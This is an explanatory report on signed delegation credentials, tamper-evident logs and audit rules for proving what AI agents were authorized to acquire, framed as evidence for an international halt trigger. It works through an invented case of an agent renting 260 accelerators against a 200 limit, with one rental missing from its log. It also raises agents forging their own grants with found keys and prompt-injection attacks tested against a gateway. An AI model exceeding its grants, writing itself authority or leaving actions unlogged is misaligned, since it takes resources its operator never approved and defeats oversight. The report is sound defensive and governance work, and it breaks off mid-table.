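# Tamper-evident delegation and action logs for proving what AI agents were authorized to do

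## What the records must show, and the basic tools

Tamper-evident delegation and action logs record what an AI agent's operator allowed it to do and what the agent then did, in a form that exposes later changes. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or other software, often without anyone approving each step. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can grant it authority. Companies want these logs for security and for settling payment disputes. The logs could also serve an international agreement on AI, as evidence of whether a *halt trigger* has been met. A halt trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges the parties to stop specified AI training if it is met. The trigger considered here is that an agent has gained computing power, money, accounts, credentials or access that its operator neither granted nor knew about.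 An *acquisition* is any gain of these resources, whether or not it was permitted.

### Why the line falls at authorization

Acquisition alone could not be a treaty's trigger for stopping frontier training, because agents open accounts and spend money every day in the course of ordinary work. In April 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) announced that coding agents could open an account with it, start a paid subscription, register a domain and collect the access token they need to put software online. The user only has to sign in with the payment company Stripe and accept Cloudflare's terms. Stripe gives the provider a payment token, so the agent never sees a card number, and by default Stripe caps the agent's spending at $100 a month with any one provider.

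Permission separates that kind of purchase from the case people worry about. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists, proposed in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* that no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Applying that rule requires a test for "unduly", and an outsider might be able to check whether the operator agreed beforehand. The statement would also bar an AI system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, so that rule already depends on evidence of approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) draws a similar distinction for a developer's internal agents, recommending tools that detect when they egregiously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs.

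A red line based on authorization can miss dangerous agents and catch harmless ones. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about red lines that would trigger large responses from developers or governments. The researchers disagreed on whether such lines work, and even supporters saw trouble in applying them. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Authorization is a concrete line of this kind. An operator can grant its agent ten thousand accelerators (the specialised chips on which AI models run) and an open budget without crossing it, however dangerous the agent. Another operator might cross it through a harmless paperwork error, even if its grants are narrow. An agreement meant to limit how much power agents hold would need a separate rule capping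 the grants themselves.

### Granted or not, disclosed or not

A *grant* is a permission issued before an action, stating who may do what, within which limits and until when. A *disclosure record* is evidence that the operator received notice of an acquisition, and when. An acquisition may have both, only a grant, only a disclosure record, or neither.

| | The operator knew | The operator did not know |
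|---|---|---|
| **The operator granted it** | Ordinary work | Permitted but unreported: a fault in reporting, and no ground for a halt |
| **The operator did not grant it** | The agent overstepped and the operator found out; much depends on what the operator did next | The case the halt trigger describes |

The lower left cell is a problem because "neither granted nor knew", read literally, excuses an operator that watches its agent exceed its limits and does nothing. Drafters could close that gap by treating any action without a grant as a breach and using disclosure only to decide how serious the breach is. But then an agent that exceeds its limits by accident and promptly reports it could also trigger a halt.

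The requirement that an operator know what its agent did also needs a deadline. Suppose an agent rents computers without permission in March, and an investigator discovers this in April and asks the operator about it. The operator learns of the rental from the question, so without a deadline it would no longer be in violation.

The timing of grants matters too, because an operator that wants to avoid halting has a strong reason to create a permission after the agent has acted. The operator issues the grants and receives the disclosures, so both answers in the table come from its own files. To settle any dispute, the records must therefore fix the order of events so that the operator cannot change it later.

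A click on an approval button does not settle the first question either. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that states that a person approves every external email. Its agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms the message in the chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the authorization server, the software that issues the firm's permissions, holds no grant covering it. Zhao cites a draft internet standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent's own interface recorded the click, and the agent's log is the record in question. At most, the click is weak evidence that the user knew about the email, because no log can show what the approver understood.

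### Who keeps the records and who has to believe them

The *developer* trains the model and is often also the operator, since AI companies run agents on their own research and engineering. The *principal* is the party that the agent acts for and gets its authority from. When an agent works inside an AI company, the developer may fill all three roles. The *harness* is the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls. It usually writes the log and normally belongs to the operator.

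The *host state* is the government where the developer operates, and it can demand documents, send inspectors and punish lies. The *verifying state* is another government, which must decide whether to believe records it had no part in making, about a company it cannot compel. Some proposals have developers report only to the host state. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* asks developers to disclose certain dangers rapidly to their home governments. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have developers demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines, though it also foresees an international body using verification methods to enforce the domestic rules. A verifying state that receives only the host government's assurance must also trust that government, which may lose as much from a halt as the developer does.

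Outside sellers are the most useful additional source of records. A cloud provider that rents computers to an agent records what it supplied so that it can bill for it, and neither the agent nor the harness writes that record. This advantage disappears when the developer owns the data centre, because no outside company is then billing for the computers.

### The rental example

Every step from here on uses the same invented example. A developer runs its own agent and grants it permission to rent accelerators from one cloud provider during March. The agent may rent at most 200 accelerators at a time and spend at most $36,000. Each accelerator costs $2.50 per hour, so the budget covers 14,400 accelerator-hours, enough to run all 200 for three days.

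The agent makes three rentals. The last begins while the other two are still running.

| Rental | Accelerator-hours | Cost | In the agent's log | On the provider's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 accelerators for 40 hours | 4,800 | $12,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 80 accelerators for 40 hours | 3,200 | $8,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 accelerators for 50 hours | 3,000 | $7,500 | No | Yes |
| **All three** | **11,000** | **$27,500** | | |

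Each rental is within the limits on its own, and the total cost is $8,500 under budget. But while all three are running, the agent holds 260 accelerators, 60 more than its grant allows.

The agent's log alone shows two rentals, $20,000 of spending and a peak of exactly 200 accelerators, all within the grant's limits. Comparing the total bill with the budget also reveals nothing wrong. Even a provider that checks each new request against the 200-accelerator limit would approve all three rentals if it didn't add what the agent already holds. Detecting the breach requires the grant and a record of all three rentals with their start and end times. The missing log entry doesn't prove that the agent deliberately hid the third rental, because a harness that crashed before writing the entry would leave the same records.

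### What a hash proves

A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always yields the same hash. If someone changes one figure in the grant, from 200 accelerators to 260, the new hash bears no visible relation to the old one. Working backward from a hash to a file is impractical. For an ideal 256-bit function, finding a different file that matches a given hash would take around 2^256 attempts. Finding any two different files that share a hash would take around 2^128, still far beyond any existing computer.

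A hash lets a party commit to a document without showing it. Suppose the developer sends the verifying state the hash of its grant on 1 March and keeps the grant confidential. If a dispute arises in April, the developer hands over the grant and the state computes its hash. A match shows that this exact file existed when the state received the original hash.

A matching hash doesn't show who wrote the file or whether its contents are true. The developer might have sent hashes of two grants on 1 March, one for 200 accelerators and one for 300, planning to reveal whichever suited it later, so the state needs a rule that only one grant can be in force. If the developer gives the hash to nobody, it can alter the file and recompute the hash, and the two will still match. If a record is short and predictable, an outsider who has its hash can work out the contents by hashing every plausible combination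 of limits and dates until one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

Hashes also tie separate records to the same object. In Zhao's email example, the grant includes the hash of the attachment that the agent may send, and the mail gateway computes the hash of the attachment it delivers. If the two hashes match, an auditor knows that the person approved the exact file that the gateway delivered, without trusting the agent's description of it. An operator can protect a whole log in the same way by chaining hashes together.

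### What a signature proves

A *digital signature* connects a document to a key. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing software typically hashes the document and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the document. Forging a signature without the private key should be infeasible.

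A *delegation credential* is a signed, machine-readable grant that the agent presents when it acts. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) describe a credential that contains the agent's identity, its permissions and their scope, information about the user, and signatures. A service can use it to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that the person permitted the action. For an agent that buys a flight, they recommend authorizing it at specific booking services, which store the user's card securely and can enforce a spending limit. If the user instead pasted card details into the prompt and told the agent to stay within budget, protection would depend entirely on the agent obeying.

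A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this document, but not who signed it. A thief with the key can sign, and so can an agent that finds the key on its operator's servers. Such an agent could write itself a grant for 260 accelerators, and the signature would verify. The verifying state must also learn from a source it trusts that the public key belongs to the developer.

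A signature also doesn't prove when a grant was signed. The developer can sign a grant on 10 April but date it 1 March, and the signature will still be valid. Proving that the grant came first requires someone other than the developer to have held the grant, or its hash, before the rental began. Neither hashes nor signatures can reveal that an entry was never written. If the developer logs only two of the three rentals, then hashes and signs the log, the hash and signature will still verify.

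A signature that is secure today may become forgeable later. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the signatures now used on agents' credentials are affected. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes the move NIST was already managing away from algorithms that a quantum computer could break. Under a halt agreement, forgery would cast doubt on old records, because a genuine signature from March would look the same as one forged last week. Grants that a foreign government may examine years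 later therefore need signatures that use the newer algorithms. They also need a copy of each grant's hash placed with an outside party while the old signature is still secure.

### How ready the parts are

Some of these tools are much more mature than others. Hashes and signatures have been in everyday use for decades. Systems that identify a running piece of software are also in production, and *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agents, rates authentication (confirming who or what is acting) as the most mature function. Existing protocols handle a single step of delegation well, but the survey finds no deployed standard for verifying a chain in which one agent passes authority to another, which passes it on again. Ordinary practice is further behind. The paper cites an analysis in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities,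 while 45.6% ran them on shared keys, which would make it hard to tell which agent rented what.

Work on payments is moving faster, perhaps because merchants and banks need proof when a customer disputes a charge. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, describes signed "mandates" that record what a user has authorized an agent to buy and on what budget. Google and Mastercard have contributed designs, and standardization is still under way. Arrangements between governments are less settled. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. It concludes that the verification mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

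Published proposals for halting AI development mostly rely on triggers other than records of what agents have obtained. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would have states halt potentially unsafe training once government AI safety institutes judge that AI is too close to escaping control. *Coordinated Pausing* would have developers stop certain work when one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and it points to early tests of whether agents can acquire resources and copy themselves. Such tests measure what an agent could obtain under observation, whereas grants, logs and providers' bills are evidence of what it did obtain,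 which is in some ways easier to establish.

No known published agreement or proposal makes a halt depend on records of what an operator authorized its agents to acquire. Businesses use several of the components, but no one has tested them together as a halt trigger.

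## Writing a claim that can be checked

A developer's statement that "our agents only acquire what we allow" is too vague to check. In the rental example, it is true if "what we allow" means the $36,000 budget, but false if it means the limit of 200 accelerators at a time. It is also true according to the agent's log but false according to the provider's bill. The statement doesn't specify an agent or a month either. If a bill appeared to contradict it, the developer could reply that a newer policy had already taken effect, or that the agent was a test system. Either reply might be honest, and a foreign government would have no basis for rejecting it.

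### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao calls a claim about an agent *auditable* when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the decision rule for reaching a verdict from those records. The records must also be obtainable. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four.

The parties have to settle all four before they read any record, because someone who has already seen the evidence can choose a rule to fit it. A developer that wrote its decision rule after receiving the March bill would compare total spending with the budget and pass.

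Naming a record's writers matters because trust in the record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. This concern is shared outside the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of the tools a model used and the actions it took, and adds that the developer need not be the only one holding them.

Early agreement also gives the parties time to notice a missing field. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the framework that Zhao extends, shows that if a policy depends on information that none of the relevant records contains, no verdict is possible, however many events the log holds. Suppose the provider's bill gives the size and length of each rental but not its start time. If all three rentals overlapped, the peak was 260 accelerators. If the third began after the other two ended,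 the peak was at most 200. More bills in the same format would not settle which happened. The provider can easily record start times if someone asks before March, but perhaps not afterwards.

Current drafts of technical standards leave gaps of this kind. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier version of the draft internet standard that Zhao cites. It lists seven items that every audit record must contain, including the agent's identity, the action it requested and whether the system authorized it. Zhao points out that the list omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the agent asked to rent accelerators and got permission, without recording how many.

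### Three verdicts

*Auditable Agents* judges one action at a time. Zhao gives one of three verdicts on a claim that covers many actions, such as "every rental in March met the policy."

The claim is *contradicted* when the required records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. If the breach is the absence of something, such as a grant that nobody issued, the record that should hold the grant must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the grant might exist but be missing from the record.

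The claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action met the policy.

In all other cases it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the record that would have settled the question.

The claim is much easier to contradict than to support. One proven exception is enough to contradict it, but even ten thousand compliant rentals don't support it without evidence that no other rental went unrecorded. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that records written only by the party under audit can never provide that evidence.

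### The email case

The firm in Zhao's invented case says that a person approves every external email. Zhao turns this into a claim that an auditor can test: whenever the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, the email complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a grant must cover each such email. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email was sent. Permissions that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them as a batch.

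The new claim is narrower than the old one because it no longer covers emails without attachments. That is acceptable here because it makes the claim more precise, but a developer could narrow a claim the same way to exclude everything risky, then report a well-supported claim about the remainder. A verifying state should therefore negotiate the scope as hard as it negotiates the decision rule.

Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. Zhao then varies what the auditor has.

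At first, the only evidence is the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. It shows what the agent could do but doesn't record any emails, so the March claim can't be confirmed or refuted.

The next three records agree. The agent's log lists a grant for one email. The authorization server recorded a user approving that grant, for the same recipient and attachment hash, at 10:02:11. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later and computed a matching hash. This email met the policy, but the claim as a whole holds only if every other delivery also matches a grant.

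The user confirmed the email to the press address only in the chat window, so the server's log holds no grant for it and the email contradicts the claim. Kasselman and colleagues would have the agent turn such a confirmation into a request to the authorization server, which could then notify the user through an authenticator app on their phone. A system outside the agent would then record the approval and tie it to a particular request. Kasselman and colleagues concede that approvals during a task may need further design work.

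This verdict depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant covering the email. If the firm had lost even an hour of that log from before the email was sent, it could argue that someone gave the approval during that hour.

In Zhao's fourth situation, the agent's log lists no grant for another email and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but one may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. This matters for a halt agreement because a developer that expects a bad verdict would otherwise gain by losing the log. The agreement could penalise the loss itself without assuming anything about what the log contained.

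In the last situation, the agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies, but the log lists three emails and the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on the fourth email stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending software, shows who sent it.

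This method has two problems for a government that wants to borrow it. First, Zhao wrote the records for teaching and has not tested the approach. A proper test would plant known violations in complete records, delete fields or whole logs, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict. Second, the proofs treat a writer as independent if it is outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it, so a mail gateway run by another team at the same firm qualifies. That may satisfy the firm's own auditors, but to a verifying state, all three records in the email case come from one party because both teams answer to the same management.

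### The worksheet for the rental

Zhao's worksheet has a row for each element of the claim. The rental requires two worksheets, one for each condition of the halt trigger. The notice rule below and its 24-hour deadline are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Granted | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim as stated** | "Our agents only acquire what we allow." | "We know what our agents acquire." |
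| **Policy and version** | March grant, version 1, which an employee approved in advance: one named provider, at most 200 accelerators at a time, at most $36,000 | Notice rule, version 1: a named employee receives notice of each rental within 24 hours of its start |
| **Actions and period** | Every accelerator rental the agent makes, from any provider, 1–31 March | The same rentals |
| **Records and writers** | Grant (developer) and its hash (verifying state); bill with start times, end times and account used (provider); action log (harness) | Notices (developer), with the hash and arrival time of each (verifying state); bill (provider) |
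| **Decision rule** | Contradicted if a rental, added to those still running, breaks a limit of the grant; supported if the records cover every rental and none does; otherwise undecidable | Contradicted if the complete notice record lacks a timely notice for any rental; supported if the records cover every rental and each has one; otherwise undecidable |
| **Result** | Contradicted by the third rental, which brings the total to 260 | Undecidable: nobody has produced the notices |
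| **Out of reach** | Whether the agent meant to exceed its limit | Whether the employee read or understood the notice |

Unlike P-7, which tests each email separately, the decision rule for grants adds up the rentals that run at the same time.

If a grant counts only when its hash reached the verifying state before the rental, the state knows its list of grants is complete because it keeps the list itself. The developer would want a signed receipt for each hash, because a hostile government could otherwise deny receiving it.

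Contradicting the first claim also requires proof that the agent placed the third order. That rental is missing from the agent's log, just as the fourth email was, and an engineer using the same account would produce the same bill. The result in the table assumes that only the agent can use the account. Many companies run their agents on shared keys, and in those cases the claim could not be decided. The drafters could instead widen the claim to cover every order placed from the agent's account, whoever placed it. It would then not matter if someone else placed the order, but a staff member's purchase could halt training.

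Even without the third rental, the bill could not support the first claim, because the agent might have rented from a second provider. That rental would be an ungranted acquisition of the kind the trigger describes, but the first provider's bill would not show it. The bill could support a claim restricted to the named provider, but that claim would not cover rentals from other providers.

The two verdicts also have to concern the same acquisition. If the developer received notice of the third rental on time but notice of the first one late, both claims would be contradicted, one by an ungranted rental and the other by a rental reported late, but no single rental would be both. A treaty that combined the two overall verdicts would call for a halt that its own trigger does not justify. The worksheet therefore has to record a result for each rental.

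### What auditing lends, and what it leaves behind

Zhao adapts these preconditions from professional auditing. Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, an auditor must establish before starting that the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The auditor must also expect to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion. In Zhao's version, the policy supplies the criteria and the named records supply the evidence. Zhao also borrows, from the standards for financial audits, the distinction between checking that recorded events happened and checking that every event was recorded.

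Two other rules in the IAASB standard would suit a halt agreement. If a client restricts the work so tightly that the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the auditor must normally refuse the job. The terms can change partway through only with a reasonable justification, and the auditor may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. A developer could not then switch from the accelerator limit to the budget after the bill arrived.

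Zhao leaves out materiality, sampling and the independence of the auditor. An error is material if it is large enough to matter to the people relying on the report. Without a materiality threshold, one extra accelerator for one minute contradicts the claim as fully as 60 extra for two days. That is tolerable for an internal audit, but a rule that stops frontier training needs a minimum size for discrepancies. Sampling would let an auditor examine some of the rentals and draw conclusions about the rest. This is practical for an agent that makes thousands of purchases, but it could easily miss the one that matters. Independence is the hardest of the three to add between states, because each government has an interest in the verdict.

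### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. For every other system, it does not specify which records would prove or disprove a particular claim, or who should write them.

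These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. Annex III had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes, and covers areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. An agent that rents computers for AI research does not obviously fall under any of them. The Act covers foreign companies that place AI systems on the EU market, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, but it probably does not cover a developer that runs an agent only for itself outside the EU.

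The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations, stop it, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A log of approvals does not show whether they were aware of this bias. Asking a person to confirm every action may make the bias worse, which is one reason Zhao prefers a grant for a limited batch of actions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related criticism that current logs typically capture inputs, outputs and tool calls but miss breakdowns in delegation and oversight.

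The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office order operators of the systems it supervises to provide access to those systems and retain the documents needed to assess compliance. It can also fine operators for misleading answers. These powers don't help with an event that nobody recorded. A verifying state has no such powers over a company abroad, so the agreement would have to name the records and require the host state to ensure they are kept.

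## Identifying the agent and signing what it may acquire

The worksheet for the rental relies on a March grant that an employee approved in advance. If that approval exists only in an email or a chat window, the cloud provider has nothing to check when the agent places an order. The developer has to turn the approval into a credential that the provider's software can read and test. This requires the developer to identify the agent and the party it acts for, write down the limits, and sign them. The provider must then be able to verify the credential and find out whether the developer has withdrawn it.

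### Which agent holds the permission

"The agent" could mean a program, one version of it or one running copy, and the choice affects how much the agent can acquire. If the developer runs six copies of its purchasing agent and each has its own limit of 200 accelerators, together they can rent 1,200 without breaking a rule. If the grant names only one copy and that copy crashes, its replacement can't use the grant.

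Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers discussed this ambiguity at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Attaching the acquisition limit to the grant can avoid the problem, because every copy using the grant then draws on the same 200. Each copy still needs its own identity so that investigators can tell which one placed an order.

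An AI agent's version includes its model, tools and standing instructions as well as its code, because a change to any of them can alter what the agent does. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity tied to verifiable facts, such as the signature of its current code and model. The system would check those facts again at every critical operation, so that a company could isolate an altered agent and cut off its access. If the developer replaced the model on 12 March, the agent would need a new identity, and the grant would have to say whether it covered the new version. The developer's signature shows only which software it registered, and a different program may have run, so a foreign government would also want *attestation*, which is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software was running.

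An IETF working group is developing a standard way to identify running agents. It has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which continued from September 2026 as the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). IDPro's *Assembly Required* explains the draft's premise that an agent is a workload, the industry's word for running software, and that companies already give workloads identifiers and credentials on a huge scale. The drafters therefore saw no need for a new protocol, only for guidance on combining existing ones.

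In the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, each agent has exactly one identifier. An issuing service examines evidence about the software, then issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a key. The agent uses the key to prove that its requests are its own. IETF (2026) arranges the components in layers, with the identifier at the bottom and authorization further up. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so a spending limit is no use if the wrong program has the agent's identity.

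AIMS has rivals, and Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found the field so crowded that two independent proposals had ended up with the same name, AAuth. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) how companies might identify agents and which details about them are essential. An international agreement drafted now should probably specify what a credential must contain and leave the format open.

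### Whose authority the agent uses

Much online delegation already uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service use another on a person's behalf without receiving the person's password. South and colleagues give the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in and agrees, and an authorization server issues a token that the calendar service sends to the airline.

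In an extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the agent sends the authorization server one token for the person or company whose authority it wants to use, and another for itself. If the server's policy allows the combination, it returns a new token whose "sub" (subject) field identifies the person or company and whose "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. The provider can then see that an agent placed the order and on whose behalf. Without the actor field, the order would look as if the employee had placed it, which the standard calls impersonation.

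When one agent hands work to another, the server can nest the earlier actor inside the new actor field. An investigator can read the nested fields as a history of who passed authority to whom, but the standard tells services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to accept a request. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds that recording a delegation chain does not reduce the authority passed along it.

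South and colleagues adapted this machinery to AI agents in January 2025, and later designs share much of its structure. Their framework uses three tokens. An ID token, issued by the user's login service, describes the user. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its capabilities and known limitations. The user signs a delegation token, which contains references to the other two, such as their hashes. Those hashes prevent anyone from transferring the permission to a different agent. The delegation token should also include an expiry time or a location where a service can check for revocation, and it may include an address for logging the agent's actions.

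The token also gives the receiving service the agent's limits. South and colleagues describe a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it access to every record, including a video that the agent cannot process. The agent diagnoses from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the credential had included the limitation, the portal could have requested a human review. A cloud provider would likewise be unaware of the 200-accelerator limit if it appeared only in the agent's instructions.

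The provider and the verifying state may not need the name of the employee who approved the grant. Flanagan observes that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who gave it, and warns that identifiers linking an agent's activities across services could expose a great deal about the person behind it. A developer would similarly worry about showing a foreign government which staff approve its computing. The credential could name a role instead, and the host state could find out who held it.

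### The credential for the March rental

The credential below is invented, like the rental itself, and contains what a provider would need to check an order.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| **Grant** | March grant, version 1 |
| **Principal** | The developer, through an employee with authority to approve computing |
| **Agent** | The purchasing agent's identifier, with hashes of its code, model and standing instructions |
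| **Permitted action** | Rent accelerators from one named provider |
| **Limit at any moment** | 200 accelerators, counting every rental then running under this grant |
| **Total spending** | $36,000, counting every rental under this grant |
| **Valid** | From the start of 1 March to the end of 31 March, UTC |
| **Sub-agents** | Allowed, one level down; their rentals count toward the same two limits |
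| **Revocation** | Address where the provider checks that the grant is still in force |
| **Signature** | The employee's signature over all the fields above |

To place an order, the agent sends the provider this grant, its own short-lived identity credential, and a signed request stating the number of accelerators and the length of the rental. The provider verifies the employee's signature on the grant with a public key it already trusts. It checks that the grant names this agent and this provider, that the date falls within March, and that the developer has not revoked the grant. It then verifies the signature on the request with the key in the agent's identity credential. Someone who had copied the grant in transit would fail this check because they would not have the agent's private key.

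Many agents have no such protection. NIST's post *Back to the Future* (August 2026) warns that developers often give agents *bearer tokens* or fixed keys, which work for anyone who holds them, and leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST urges companies to use existing methods for tying a token to its holder's key. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post on designing systems that manage agents' identities, followed in October.

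### Why the provider needs a running total

All three March orders would pass the checks described so far, so to catch the breach the provider has to count the accelerators the agent already holds under the grant. If the agent holds *H* and orders *n* more, the provider should accept only if *H* + *n* is at most 200.

| Order | Checked alone | Already running | Total if accepted | Correct decision |
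|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 accelerators | Passes | 0 | 120 | Accept |
| 80 accelerators | Passes | 120 | 200 | Accept |
| 60 accelerators | Passes | 200 | 260 | Refuse |

The count of rented accelerators must fall when a rental ends. Once the rental of 120 ends, an order for 60 would bring the total to only 140 and should go through. The spending total does not fall, because money spent does not come back. A provider that stored both limits as budgets to use up would refuse legitimate orders for the rest of the month after the first 200 accelerators were rented.

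The count can also fail when two orders arrive at almost the same time. Suppose the agent holds 120 accelerators, and its orders for 80 and 60 reach two of the provider's servers in the same second. Each server reads a total of 120 and accepts its order, since 120 + 80 and 120 + 60 are both within the limit, but the agent ends up with 260. The provider therefore has to process orders under the same grant one at a time.

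A grant that allowed two providers would be harder to enforce, because neither would know what the agent rents from the other. The developer could split the limit between them, say 120 and 80, but this would be less flexible. Alternatively, both providers could check a shared counter before accepting an order, but someone would have to run it.

This weakness is common in current systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 primary sources and names two main unresolved gaps: enforcing rules at the moment an agent acts, and limiting what individually permitted actions add up to ("aggregation bounds").

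A provider also has little commercial reason to refuse an order from a customer who can pay. An agreement could require the provider to enforce the limits in any grant it receives. A weaker rule would only require it to print the grant's number beside each rental on the bill. This would not stop the third rental, but it would make the total of 260 easy to calculate afterwards.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

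An agent with a large task often divides it among *sub-agents*, which may create more of their own. Each step could hand on too much authority. Muruaga's system gives every agent in a chain a *scope* with four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*), and the combinations of actions it may not perform (*X*). When authority passes on, software outside the model combines the parent's scope with the scope allowed for the sub-agent's role:

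*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The sub-agent keeps only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and is subject to the prohibitions in either. If the purchasing agent may rent and cancel accelerators, and a sub-agent's role allows it to rent accelerators and send email, the sub-agent may only rent accelerators.

Budgets also narrow as authority is delegated, and whatever the parent has already spent counts against the sub-agent's limit. After the first two March rentals, the purchasing agent has used $20,000 of its $36,000, so a new sub-agent can spend at most $16,000. Muruaga uses this rule to prove that a sub-agent can never reach resources its parent could not, because at each step of the chain the resources in scope and the spending ceiling cannot grow, and the amount already used cannot fall. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent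 therefore gains only the resources and remaining budget available to that sub-agent.

The proof covers a single chain of delegation, so it does not limit what several sub-agents hold in total. Surapani and colleagues note that real delegation also branches and merges. Two sub-agents could each receive a limit of 200 accelerators, no higher than their parent's, and together rent 400. The March credential prevents this by counting sub-agents' rentals toward the same limits, provided that each order identifies the grant it comes from.

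### How well a gateway holds an agent to its limits

Muruaga built and tested a version of this system in August 2026. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and applies six checks to every action. It confirms who is acting, and it compares the action with the agent's scope, budget and earlier actions in the session. It ties the request to the current task and policy version so an agent cannot reuse an old permission. High-impact actions need a single-use approval. The gateway refuses to act if it cannot write to the evidence store, and it blocks actions that do not fit the task the user declared.

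The gateway compares an action with earlier ones to catch steps that are harmful only in combination. For example, an agent may have permission to read confidential documents and to email outsiders, but the gateway can forbid it from doing both in one session.

The tests cover 3,154 cases, mostly from public benchmarks in which an attacker tries to misuse an agent. On InjecAgent, Muruaga checked whether the gateway would block the attacker's tool call, so the attack success rate without the gateway is 100% by design. On AgentDojo, Muruaga simulated a compromised model by inserting the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one.

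| Attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
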